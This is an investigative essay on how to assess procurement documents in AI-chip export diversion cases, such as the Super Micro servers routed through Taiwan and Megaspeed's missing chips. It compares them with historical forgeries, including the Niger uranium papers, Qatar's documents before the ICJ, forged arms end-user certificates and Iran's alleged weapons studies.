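Super Micro is not a defendant. In August it announced that it had disciplined or dismissed staff in sales, technical support and business development after an internal investigation (Fortune, 2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

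### 130 servers for a data centre that could not hold them

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, announced charges over Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist of approved customers and document who would use the servers and for what. Nvidia and Super Micro both verified those documents, and the buyer could not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from the two companies also had to visit the site.

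Nobody has made public how the buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, got onto the whitelist. Its inclusion is odd because it was a server sales company, and whitelisted companies may not resell servers. From February 2025, the two men who ran it, both surnamed Chen, allegedly planned to resell them.

They stated in their paperwork that 130 servers would stay in Taiwan, in a data centre run by Chief Telecom. The order went through Albatron Technology, a publicly listed distributor. Domino Theory cites the Taiwanese paper Digitimes for the view that using a listed intermediary kept Super Micro from asking where the money came from.

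Chief Telecom did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 of these machines. The site visit was meant to catch such problems, and prosecutors say the defendants knew about the shortfall and concealed it. An Nvidia distribution manager surnamed Chang, who is not the Steven Chang of the New York case, allegedly asked Nvidia to approve the order, saying the required verification was complete. Domino Theory writes that he assured his superiors the inspection had gone well.

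The Taiwanese report *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026) describes forged documents and a fake machine room. Another, *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*, from the broadcaster SETN, mentions a fictitious lease and a pretence that the room was in operation.

These accounts do not establish what, if anything, an honest visitor saw. Technicians may have toured a convincing room and been fooled, in which case better training or a check of the electricity supply might have stopped the sale. But if the man who reported the result was part of the plan, as prosecutors allege, he could have reported a pass whatever the technicians found.

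### Adding up the deliveries

Super Micro agreed to sell Flying Tiger all 130 servers, which Flying Tiger took in three transactions. It received two servers before its first customer ran out of money, and Albatron's chief executive allegedly found it a Chinese buyer instead. Flying Tiger then obtained 64 more by giving Super Micro's Taiwan branch a false statement, and later obtained the remaining 64.

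The sellers sent 50 of the first 66 servers to China through Indonesia and the other 16 directly. Of the last 64, eight went to China through Japan and Hong Kong, and Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56. That puts 74 of the 130 servers in China and 56 in Taiwan. At eight chips each, the 74 would hold 592 chips.

The prosecutors' figures reconcile, but someone with only the order papers could count the same servers twice by adding an order for 130 to the two later deliveries of 64, for a total of 258.

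Flying Tiger told the sellers that the servers would stay in Taiwan, but somebody declared the intercepted 56 for Japan, according to The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*. Super Micro had the end-user papers and customs had the declaration, so comparing the two would have shown that one was untrue. The comparison could still have failed. SETN's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* reports that the group also forged export documents, and a false description of the goods could have hidden that both documents covered the same servers.

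Customs officers, not the sellers' own checks, stopped the last batch. The wider case grew out of a drugs investigation, according to SETN. Super Micro has said that its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two employees.

### Insiders at seven companies

The eight main defendants worked at seven companies, which together handled most of the records an investigator would want to compare.

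| Company | Its part in the sale | Who faces charges |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Taiwan office | Approved the buyer and released the chips | Chang, a distribution manager |
| Super Micro's Taiwan branch | Sold the servers | Lin and Wang, sales managers |
| Albatron Technology | Distributor | Lu, chief executive |
| Chief Telecom | Ran the data centre named in the papers | Tsai, a project manager |
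| Flying Tiger Technology | Buyer | Chen, president |
| Chance See International | Cleared goods through customs | Yu, head of the company |
| Long Wins | Trading company | Another Wang, head of the company |

If someone at Super Micro's California headquarters had become suspicious and called Chief Telecom to ask whether the servers were going there, the call might have gone to the project manager for the order, who is now a defendant. A question to Nvidia about the site visit might have gone to Chang, so both answers could have come from members of the same group.

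In their document, prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, according to *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS NewsHour. They want the maximum sentence of five years for him. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) describes this as the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling. Nvidia says it will work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations.

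The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) explains that the main charges are breach of trust and forgery because sending these chips to China is not itself a crime in Taiwan. This helps anyone studying procurement papers, because a court hearing a forgery charge there will have to consider the documents themselves. A US export trial depends mainly on where the goods went and whether anyone had a licence, and the jury may never rule on a particular invoice.

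Some of the untrue papers in the case may not be forgeries. An end-user statement that Flying Tiger signed itself would be false but not forged. A Chief Telecom project manager is among the accused, so the lease may have come from inside the company and might also be false rather than forged.

Some reports list eight defendants and others nine, and both numbers are right. Eight people are charged with breach of trust and forgery. The ninth, surnamed Ho, runs Quintai Electronics and is charged in a related case about money taken from Albatron (Taipei Times, 2026). Lin and Lu are defendants in both cases. The second Chen, who was in charge of Flying Tiger, is wanted but had not been indicted, so neither number includes him.

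There are two Chens, two Wangs and a Chang in each country's case, so surnames alone don't reliably identify people. Focus Taiwan reports that the Chen who is still at large received more than $21.2 million from the resales. Domino Theory says the money went to the other Chen, Flying Tiger's president. An investigator who matched a bank transfer to "Chen of Flying Tiger" could accuse the wrong man even when using only genuine documents.

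### When an honest seller confirms something untrue

Suppose a journalist had obtained a genuine message in September 2025 about Company-1's servers going to China, and asked Super Micro whether the servers were still in Southeast Asia. An honest compliance officer could have found an audit that counted 2,107 units and said yes. The journalist might then have dismissed the message as fake.

An innocent buyer facing a fabricated trail will point to the inspections it has passed, but since March 2026 its accuser can reply that Company-1 passed an inspection too. The reply has some force, but it could be used to dismiss any inspection of any company, so it is not evidence against a particular buyer. The accuser should have to produce some sign of staging, such as a replica, a witness from the warehouse, or a serial number found on a working server somewhere else.

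Props can also support a false accusation. A photograph of labelled Super Micro boxes in a foreign ministry's warehouse would look like proof that the ministry has the chips. But the replicas in Company-1's warehouses allegedly had the right boxes and serial-number stickers with no working chips inside. Anyone who knows or copies a serial number can put it on a sticker, so a photograph of the sticker cannot establish where the server with that number is.

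An accuser could also use Super Micro's history. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, and the Commerce Department charged it with falsely stating on export declarations that it needed no licence. Gerut points out the resemblance to the new case, in which the goods also went through a third country. That record makes an accusation against a Super Micro customer easier to believe, whether true or false, which would give a forger a reason to use the company's letterhead.

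One set of papers in the Taiwanese case comes close to an invented purchase. Ho allegedly issued four false invoices to Lu to conceal where the proceeds were going, and about NT$39 million left Albatron as a result. If the invoices were for goods that nobody supplied, Albatron's accounts would show a purchase and its bank records would show a matching payment. That payment would not be evidence of a real purchase, because the invoices would have been written to obtain it.

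An insider could do something similar to frame a buyer, by entering an order the buyer never placed. Prosecutors do not allege this in either case. The seller would confirm the order in good faith, as it might have confirmed the August count. But without accomplices elsewhere, there would be no incoming payment or shipment to match the order.

When a seller confirms part of a disputed trail, it helps to ask how the seller knows. Super Micro could know from its own bank account that Company-1 had paid, and from its own loading dock that servers had left. But it had only been told that Company-1 was the end user, and the people who told it included a member of its board.

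## Forged papers in earlier disputes between states

Some papers in disputes between governments have described a purchase that never took place, unlike the papers in the chip prosecutions. In the best-known case, somebody forged an agreement for Niger, a West African country with two uranium mines, to sell uranium to Iraq. The United States and Britain were then accusing Iraq of reviving its nuclear weapons programme, and the forgery seemed to supply the procurement record that their accusation lacked.

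### How the Niger papers travelled

The agreement supposedly dated from July 2000 and covered 500 tons a year of yellowcake, the uranium concentrate that enrichment starts from. At first American officials had only descriptions of the papers. These came from a foreign intelligence service, and the CIA passed them on in three reports. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* dates the first two to 15 October 2001 and 5 February 2002. The third followed on 25 March 2002, according to the Senate intelligence committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

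On 18 February 2002, the US embassy in Niger cabled Washington that the names of the officials in the report "track closely" with those of the people it knew in those or related posts. However, the report gave annual uranium output as 4,000 tons, 1,000 more than the mining companies claimed. The embassy advised Washington not to dismiss the story out of hand.

The three reports named seven people, including two junior officials who did not hold the posts given. An American diplomat who had just returned from the embassy noticed nothing wrong. One report also gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday when it was a Friday, a mistake that anyone could spot without knowing about Niger. That date fell on a Wednesday in 1999, so the forger may have changed the year on an older text and forgotten to change the weekday.

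On 1 March 2002, State Department analysts judged that Niger was unlikely to have sold uranium to Iraq, because France controlled Niger's uranium industry and would act to block a sale. Cirincione (2004) adds in *Niger Uranium* that the alleged 500 tons was about a sixth of Niger's annual production, and that the French-led consortium sold the uranium to its own members before it was mined. Iraq also already had more than 500 tons of natural uranium under international seal.

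This reasoning holds however convincing the papers look, but it is stronger evidence that nothing was delivered than that no one signed a deal. The State Department analysts acknowledged that some officials in Niger might have conspired to arrange a sale for personal gain.

In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency learned little from this, because they expected Niger to deny a deal whether or not it had made one.

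The papers reached the US government on 9 October 2002, when an Italian journalist gave a set to the embassy in Rome. That month, State Department analysts thought they were probably not authentic, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*. The CIA's nuclear analysts did not get copies until January 2003, after the State Department had sent the agency two messages about a suspected forgery. The CIA had still not tested the papers when President George W. Bush told Congress on 28 January that Britain had learned of recent Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

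### What the inspectors found

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were working in Iraq for the UN Security Council, had been asking what evidence supported the accusation. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by a US national laboratory, one of the inspectors recalls that finding out took a few months. The CIA sent copies of the documents for the inspectors on 4 February 2003. CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), dated 11 March, notes that the United States expressed concern about the documents' veracity when it handed them over.

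The documents ran to about a dozen pages, and the inspector found it obvious that they were wrong once he could sit down with them for "a couple of hours". On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations were unfounded. The CIA did not dispute this in its paper four days later.

ElBaradei's statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, explains how IAEA staff tested the papers. The staff compared their form, format, contents and signatures with those of letters from various parts of Niger's government. Outside experts agreed with the result.

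The comparison turned up faulty letterheads and stamps, misspelled words, wrong titles and forged signatures. Sources told CNN (2003) that the signature of Niger's president looked "childlike". The inspectors could identify other errors from public facts alone. The agreement relied on an out-of-date legal provision and gave Wednesday as the weekday for a date that fell on another day. A letter dated October 2000 was on the letterhead of a 1980s military government and carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office long before.

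CNN's sources said this minister had been out of office for 14 years, while Walsh, in *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war*, says 11. Both figures put the minister's departure in 1989 if CNN's sources counted back from 2003 and Walsh from the date on the letter.

Niger had denied the sale, but its genuine letters were far more useful than its denial, because a guilty government would also deny a sale. Such a government might also hand over misleading sample letters, but it could not change the calendar or the year in which a minister left office.

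When Walsh visited Niger after the invasion, the president's secretary and the former ambassador to Rome both told him that the government had never seen the papers. If so, Niger had answered the accusation without being able to point out errors in the evidence.

### Who sold the Niger papers

The papers came from Niger's small embassy in Rome, according to Walsh. Western intelligence officials claimed that an underpaid African diplomat had sold them to Italian intelligence for a few thousand dollars, and that Italy had passed the information to Britain, which gave it to the United States. The Independent's *'Niger was an ideal choice. We cannot defend ourselves easily'* reports that Britain denied having seen the papers before 2003. Italy denied giving them to either government, according to Fox News, although the head of an Italian parliamentary committee said Italy might have passed on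 the claims informally.

Rocco Martino, an Italian who traded in information, later admitted helping to circulate the papers but said somebody had duped him. In 2005 the FBI concluded that the forgery was more likely a scheme to make money than an attempt to influence policy. Niger's minister of mines had suspected a political purpose, telling Walsh that the Americans and British "wanted to make war" and needed an argument.

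Both explanations could be partly right, because a person who forges for money has to produce something a buyer wants. Similarly, the IAEA inspector believed that the papers had passed through many hands unchallenged because officials shaped their work to please superiors who expected proof of an Iraqi nuclear programme. The State Department's doubts show that this did not happen everywhere.

### Whether Iraq had sought uranium anyway

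Iraq could still have been interested in buying uranium even though the contract was forged. On 24 September 2002, the British government had claimed only that Iraq had "sought" significant quantities of uranium from Africa, and Prime Minister Tony Blair said in July 2003 that this claim rested on separate intelligence. That intelligence appears to have concerned a visit by Iraqi officials to Niger in 1999.

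A British inquiry under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, called the claim "well-founded" in 2004. It reasoned that uranium made up about three-quarters of Niger's exports and that Iraq had bought uranium there before. It also pointed out that Britain had made its assessment without the forged papers, so their exposure did not undermine that assessment. The inquiry found no conclusive evidence of a purchase.

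Nobody seriously disputes that Iraqis visited Niger. Iraq told the IAEA that one of its officials had travelled to Niger and other African countries in February 1999, and suggested that the trip had prompted the reports. The former prime minister whom Wilson met said a businessman had pressed him to see an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took the phrase to mean uranium and let the matter drop because of UN sanctions.

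These accounts make Iraqi interest plausible, but the former prime minister was guessing at what his visitors wanted. After the invasion, David Kay, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons, said his team had found no conclusive proof of attempts to buy yellowcake. It had found one apparently unsolicited offer from a different African country.

The CIA concluded that the foreign service's information had come from the forged papers, and it withdrew all three of its reports in April 2003. The reports had all described the same set of papers, though they had looked like accumulating evidence. By June, CIA analysts no longer thought the other evidence was enough to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. British and American officials therefore agreed that the papers were forged but disagreed about whether the remaining evidence supported that conclusion.

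An accuser whose invoices have been discredited in a chip dispute might say, as Blair did, that it has other evidence. To judge that claim, an investigator needs to know whether the other evidence existed before anyone challenged the invoices and whether any of it came from the people who supplied them.

### Eighty-two documents in a dispute over islands

Qatar and Bahrain also fought over documents, in their case old letters and maps rather than trade papers. Both countries claimed the Hawar Islands, which Bahrain held, and the coastal area of Zubarah, which Qatar held. Qatar took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in 1991. In September 1996, Qatar submitted its main written argument with 81 documents from its ruler's archive that Bahrain said it had never known about.

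Qatar cited some of the documents to argue that Sir Charles Belgrave, the British adviser to Bahrain's government, had conspired with British officials to fake evidence before Britain awarded the islands to Bahrain in 1939. Others were supposed to show that the Ottoman Empire, Britain and neighbouring rulers had recognised the land as Qatar's.

Bahrain investigated for most of a year before it accused Qatar of relying on forgeries. Its letter to the court, State of Bahrain (1997), describes a search of twelve archives in seven countries. Most of the disputed letters were between people outside Qatar, so copies should have survived elsewhere, but the researchers found no trace of any. Qatar's experts replied that the catalogues of the main Ottoman archive in Istanbul covered only a third of its holdings and that war had destroyed other records. Those gaps could explain why many of the letters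 were missing, but they explain the absence of all 81 less convincingly.

Bahrain's historians found many errors in the documents themselves.

- Five letters had a sender or recipient who was dead on the date of the letter.
- A member of Belgrave's staff would have been ten years old when he supposedly wrote a letter in 1937. He was still alive and said that he had not written it.
- Fourteen letters between senior Ottoman officials were in Arabic, not Ottoman Turkish.
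- Twelve documents were to or from the "Vali of Hasa", a governorship that never existed. British officials had sometimes used the title by mistake, and Bahrain suggested that this had misled the forger.
- Ten documents carried seals dated between 10 and 30 years after the documents.
- On 26 documents there was a stamp of Belgrave's signature that matched none of the three he used in his career.

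The physical evidence varied in strength. Bahrain's letter shows two documents, dated 1870 and 1873, whose torn edges fit together. A single line of Turkish, from a certificate promoting an official in a telegraph office, runs across the backs of both. Qatar's experts answered that paper was scarce in the region and people reused it. That could be true of this pair, because both documents are attributed to the same author, who might have kept half a sheet for three years.

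Scarcity of paper does not explain why different people's documents were written on pieces of the same sheet in two other cases. One piece of the second sheet carried a 1939 letter from Belgrave, and the other carried a letter dated the same year from a man who had died 17 years earlier to a man who had died in 1935. A third sheet supplied the paper for a land sale statement by an island resident, two court judgments and a joint letter from Belgrave and Bahrain's ruler.

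### How Qatar's own experts disagreed

Qatar had taken some precautions. Its *Interim Report on the Question of the Authenticity of the 82 Documents* (1998) explains that it acquired the papers between 1989 and 1993 from 15 sellers and donors in nine countries, as part of an effort to build a national archive. Before submitting them, it sent a sample of its collection to Walter Koch, a forensic expert in Germany, who found no reason to doubt the age of the paper and ink.

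Koch's sample included six of the documents that Bahrain later challenged. One was a court judgment by a judge who did not appear in Bahrain's judicial records. It was on a piece of the sheet that Belgrave and the island resident had supposedly shared. Koch could reasonably find the paper old, because whoever made the documents had apparently cut it from an old book or file to pass the kind of test that Qatar commissioned.

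After Bahrain's challenge, Qatar hired two more pairs of document examiners. The first pair examined 75 originals, declared them all authentic and counted 57 different writers, whereas Bahrain's examiners had thought that every document probably came from a single source. The second pair, David Crown and Brian Carney, examined 79 documents and found flaws in 77. Their opinion carries more weight than that of the experts who supported the side that hired them, because it undermined their own client's evidence.

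Two Turkish historians, also working for Qatar, examined the 27 Ottoman documents and concluded that none was official. They suggested that the papers could be drafts, copies or translations, which would not need the proper formalities. But a draft would hardly need a seal, especially one from decades later. Qatar added that dealers might have stamped genuine old papers to raise the price. That could explain a wrong seal, but it would not explain why a letter was addressed to a man who had already died.

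The opinion most favourable to Qatar came from a research unit at Durham University, which compared the documents' contents with other records and thought that only one document raised a problem of historical context. This was weak evidence that the documents were genuine, because a forger who had read the same history would also have written letters that fitted it.

### What the Court decided

On 30 September 1998 Qatar announced that it would disregard all the challenged documents, which by then numbered 82 because Bahrain had also objected to a map. Bahrain had wanted the judges to decide first whether the papers were genuine (International Court of Justice, 1998), but they never did. The court's February 1999 order, *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (International Court of Justice, 1999), recorded Qatar's decision and directed both sides not to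 rely on the documents.

Qatar expressed regret for the inconvenience but would not accept the word "forged". The experts' evidence that most of the documents were forgeries is very strong, but the Court did not rule on the question because Qatar's withdrawal of the documents made a ruling unnecessary.

The final judgment of March 2001 gave Zubarah to Qatar and, based on Britain's 1939 decision, the Hawar Islands to Bahrain. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Fortier* (2001), Fortier, the judge Bahrain had chosen for the case, criticised the Court for merely narrating the episode. He thought the documents had "polluted" Qatar's whole case, since some of them remained in its later pleadings.

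Fortier also observed that Qatar had replaced its first argument about the islands with one based on original title and proximity. He asked why Qatar had not used this argument from the start if it was as good as Qatar now said, and noted that Qatar never answered. The question is a fair one for anyone who maintains a claim after losing the main evidence for it, though it does not refute the new argument.

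Nobody has publicly identified the forger. Bahrain suggested that Qatar might have made the documents, which Qatar called entirely false. Peter Tytell, one of Bahrain's document examiners, gives a reason to suspect the trade in old papers. He writes in *The Forensic Document Examinations in the Case Concerning Maritime Delimitation* (2006) that the documents belong to a larger group of fabrications whose full number is unknown.

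Dealers could easily have learned that Qatar was collecting documents about its history. But four donors gave Qatar 18 of the papers, so profit does not obviously explain the whole collection.

The United Arab Emirates later accused Qatar of forging documents in a different case at the same court, Courthouse News reports. The earlier episode is poor evidence for that accusation because nobody showed that Qatar made the 82 documents or knew they were false.

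### Certificates in another government's name

Arms dealers forge documents for a more practical reason. A country under a UN arms embargo cannot openly order weapons, so a broker gives the seller a forged end-user certificate naming a country that can. The Security Council appoints panels of experts to investigate such deals, and the panels can ask the named government whether it issued the certificate.

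In November 2000 an aircraft carried submachine guns from Uganda to Liberia on papers that named Guinea as the buyer. Guinea's authorities told the panel on Liberia in 2001 that they had not ordered the weapons. In October 2002 the panel reported that more than 200 tonnes of arms had been flown from Belgrade to Liberia that summer under a false Nigerian certificate. Anyone who judged by the papers alone would have listed Guinea and Nigeria as customers, though neither had bought the weapons.

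These cases, like the chip prosecutions, are hidden diversions. Because the weapons existed, the panel could establish where the aircraft had landed and did not have to rely on the named government's word alone. If Guinea had secretly ordered the guns for its own army, it would have had a reason to call the certificate a forgery, but the guns would not have gone to Monrovia.

Checking a certificate with its issuer does not expose a diversion if the issuer took part in it. Another UN panel, investigating the war in Sierra Leone, reported in December 2000 that 68 tonnes of Ukrainian weapons had arrived in Burkina Faso in March 1999 and soon gone on to Liberia. Burkina Faso's defence ministry had authorised the certificate for the shipment, so a call to the ministry would have confirmed it. In the terms used for chip papers, this certificate was authentic but false, unlike the forged Guinean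 one. Calling a server builder to check a paper trail has the same limitation, as the Super Micro and Taiwan cases suggest.

### Papers on Iran's alleged weapons studies

Iran's dispute with the IAEA lasted much longer, and no test ever established whether the papers were genuine. From 2005 the United States and other countries gave the agency material on what became known as the "alleged studies". The material described work in Iran on processing uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning the nose of a missile to hold a new payload, possibly a nuclear warhead.

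Iran called the material forged. It complained that much of it was electronic, with no originals, and lacked the security markings it would expect on secret papers. The agency could not give Iran copies of much of the material because the countries that supplied it did not allow this. Iran's complaint about access was reasonable, since an accused state cannot check fonts, signatures or file histories on a document it is only allowed to look at.

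The missing markings were weaker evidence of forgery, because a real working file might not have a "secret" stamp, and a forger trying to impress an intelligence service might well add one.

In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran did not dispute the accuracy of some of the information, but said that it concerned civil or conventional military work. Inspectors could therefore investigate that work without first proving where the papers came from. Iran's response did not prove that the rest of the information was true, because a skilled forger includes true details alongside invented ones.

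The IAEA then assessed the papers against its other information. In November 2011 it judged its information "overall, credible" because it came from more than ten countries and the agency's own enquiries, and the accounts were consistent on technical content, people, organisations and dates. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, but that the work had not advanced beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills.

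That conclusion concerned what Iran had done and did not authenticate each paper. Agreement among several countries is good evidence if they learned of the work separately. If they were passing on material from one service, their agreement would add little, like that among the CIA's three reports on Niger. The IAEA described its sources as independent, but outsiders could not check this because the suppliers' identities and much of the material stayed secret.

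Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel for the papers. Motive does not help to establish whether the papers were forged, because a forger would obviously have wanted to increase pressure on Iran, and Iran would just as obviously have wanted to deny genuine papers.

### Why people forge procurement papers

| Papers | Forger or seller | Likely motive | What exposed them | Time taken |
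|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger uranium agreement | Forger not established; Martino helped to circulate the papers | Money, according to the FBI | Niger's genuine letters, dates of office, the law and a calendar | Nearly 17 months from the first CIA report; five months from the embassy's receipt of the papers |
| Qatar's 82 documents | Forger unknown; 15 sellers and donors | Not established; possibly money | Archive searches, historical errors, seals and shared paper | Two years from filing to withdrawal |
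| Guinean and Nigerian certificates | People working for arms brokers | Profit from breaking an embargo | The named governments, and the aircraft's real destination | About 11 months for the Guinean case; a few months for the Nigerian one |
| Iran's alleged studies | No forgery established | Political pressure, if forged | Nothing settled their authenticity | About ten years to the IAEA's final assessment |

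Money is the most likely motive in more of these cases than politics. An investigator who finds no hostile government behind a set of invoices alleging chip diversion might stop suspecting forgery too soon, because anyone who believes that a newspaper, an intelligence service or a rival company will pay for proof of a diversion has a reason to forge it.

A seller can also offer the same papers to several buyers. The Niger papers went to an intelligence service and to a journalist, and each could have taken the other's copy as confirmation. When two organisations hold matching invoices, it helps to ask where each got its copy before counting the second set as further evidence.

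A state that presents forged papers may sincerely believe they are real. Qatar bought papers that it wanted to believe in, and it sent some for testing before using them. An accuser's good faith is therefore weak evidence that its documents are real.

### Mistakes that a careful forger would avoid

Most of the errors in the Niger papers came from carelessness. A forger could have avoided the worst of them with a calendar, a current list of ministers and a recent copy of the law. Genuine letters would have helped with the letterheads and stamps. The papers reportedly came from an embassy, which must have had such letters on file, so a forger may not use genuine examples even when they are available.

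Without those errors, the inspectors might have needed much longer than a couple of hours to detect the forgery. They could still have objected that Niger could hardly divert a sixth of its output without its French partners noticing, but a forger could have weakened that objection by writing the contract for only 20 tons.

Many of the mistakes in Qatar's documents were avoidable too. Better research would have kept men who had already died out of the correspondence, and using separate sheets of old paper would have prevented the torn edges from matching. Planting copies in archives in London and Istanbul would have been harder, and adding them to the registers clerks kept at the time would have been harder still.

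Ottoman archives have gaps, however, and a modern seller's accounts should have far fewer. An order's absence from a server builder's complete books is therefore stronger evidence of forgery than a letter's absence from the archives in Istanbul.

Physical tests are less useful for chip procurement records because a leaked invoice usually arrives as a file. Laboratory examiners have no tear to match or ink to date, so they have to look for other signs. Bahrain could make some of its strongest discoveries only because Qatar delivered the original documents to The Hague, three months after Bahrain asked for them. If someone uses printouts or screenshots to accuse a state, requesting the original files serves a similar purpose.

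Errors also vary in how much they prove. Honest clerks get weekdays and job titles wrong, and an invoice with one misspelled address may be genuine. It is much harder to explain a letter signed by a foreign minister who left office 11 years earlier. An investigator should check the supposed author's own files to see how often the same mistake appears in undisputed documents.

These cases probably make forgers look clumsier than they are, because they include only forgeries that were detected. An intelligence service with time and money could avoid every error the IAEA found in 2003, but it would have more trouble making its forgeries match records held by others.

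A determined accuser can also explain away almost any result. Qatar's experts called the faulty letters drafts or copies, and American analysts treated Niger's denial as what a guilty government would say. Before anyone checks the seller's books or the airline's log, it is therefore useful to ask the accuser which finding would persuade it to withdraw the papers.

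## Press and analyst claims built on procurement records

Reporters and analysts who write about Nvidia chips in China often have no indictment to work from, so they rely on tenders, investment approvals, trade databases, company filings and anonymous sources. Most of these documents are probably genuine, unlike the Niger papers, but readers can still conclude that chips were delivered when no record shows a delivery.

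### 115,000 chips for the desert

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese firms aimed to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, such as the H100 and H200, in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. Its reporters had read investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, according to a passage reproduced in skybrian-links' *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI*.

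About 70% of the 115,000 chips were meant for one compound in Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang. 3DTested puts the compound's share at 80,500 chips, which is exactly 70% of 115,000, so somebody probably calculated it from the rounded total instead of adding up orders. The figures for a smaller project, by Nyocor, are consistent. Its 625 servers, with eight H100s each, hold 5,000 chips, including 2,000 in the 250 servers of the first phase. Counting the phase and the project as separate purchases would give 7,000.

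According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, US officials doubted that China could obtain that many restricted chips. The plans called for far more than the officials thought had been smuggled into the country. Nvidia replied that smuggled products do not support efficient, scalable data centres. That is a reason to expect trouble with the project, but it doesn't show whether the chips were in China.

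Bloomberg also confirmed that there was a construction site outside Yiwu. The site is good evidence that somebody meant to build a data centre, but it would look much the same if the owner had ordered Huawei chips. The claim still became more definite as other outlets repeated it. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* states in its headline that China already has the chips, but the article describes a plan and questions whether China can get them.

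The research group Epoch AI left the Xinjiang plans out of its April 2026 list of diverted or missing chips. The omission is reasonable, because an approval does not show that any chip left a supplier. But it isn't evidence that the data centres stayed empty, since the list is organised mostly by smuggler and seller.

### What a tender can prove

A tender is a buyer's published invitation to bid on what it wants. Sellers make offers, the buyer awards a contract, and the winner then has to find the goods, deliver them and get the buyer to accept them. A tender for 100 H100 servers shows that the buyer wanted them and thought a seller might have them, but the buyer may get no bids, run out of money or accept a different chip. An investment approval comes even earlier, and a company may seek approval for more than it expects to buy, because a bigger project can attract more land, power or credit.

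Contracts are stronger evidence. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, studied Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips were part of much larger contracts, which went through firms without credentials. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents for a related New York Times investigation. Some of the buyers were on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supporting China's military modernisation.

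Even a fulfilled contract may not show a violation. Reuters reviewed Chinese tenders in 2024 and found that the buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hubei Earthquake Administration, according to a copy of its article on ourfunfanblog. Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had used stock from before the US tightened its rules in November 2023. Nvidia said that the tenders specified products widely available before the restrictions. An investigator could test that explanation with serial numbers, because chips made after the rules tightened could not have come from earlier stock.

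Nvidia's spokesman told the New York Times that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, so the tiny number in the documents did not fit that scale, according to Tom's Hardware. He may be right that 56 chips make little military difference. Nvidia had dismissed the Xinjiang plans for a different reason, that smuggled chips do not suit large data centres, but neither that response nor its response to these contracts addressed whether the chips arrived.

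In 2026, public documents linked Sharetronic, a Chinese data-centre supplier, to $92 million worth of servers with restricted chips, 300 in all. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, called this "not definitive proof" that the company broke US rules. The price works out to about $307,000 a server, which is at least plausible.

Orders can also lose their buyer at the last moment. After the US restricted remote access in November 2026, sellers offered an "unusually high" number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026). People in the trade believe the chips were meant for data centres serving Chinese firms.

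A real tender could make a forged invoice look more credible. Anyone can read the tender and copy its buyer, chip model and quantity, so a match is weak evidence that the invoice is genuine. A delivery record or a payment that the public could not have seen is much stronger evidence.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Trade databases, which compile customs and shipping records, contain errors too, but they can support a stronger claim because they cover goods that have already crossed a border. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes these figures and Nvidia's count of the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

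The difference is 50,000 chips, which may have gone to China but could also have been in a warehouse, in transit, at a site that Nvidia had not visited, or with a lawful buyer. If Nvidia finished counting before November 2025, some of the imports had not yet arrived. Epoch AI allows that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips reached China, which seems right. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials had also noticed that Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold.

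A joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments in November 2026 gave some of the history of the Megaspeed investigation. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement* (2026) reports that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that June. Agents also checked Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

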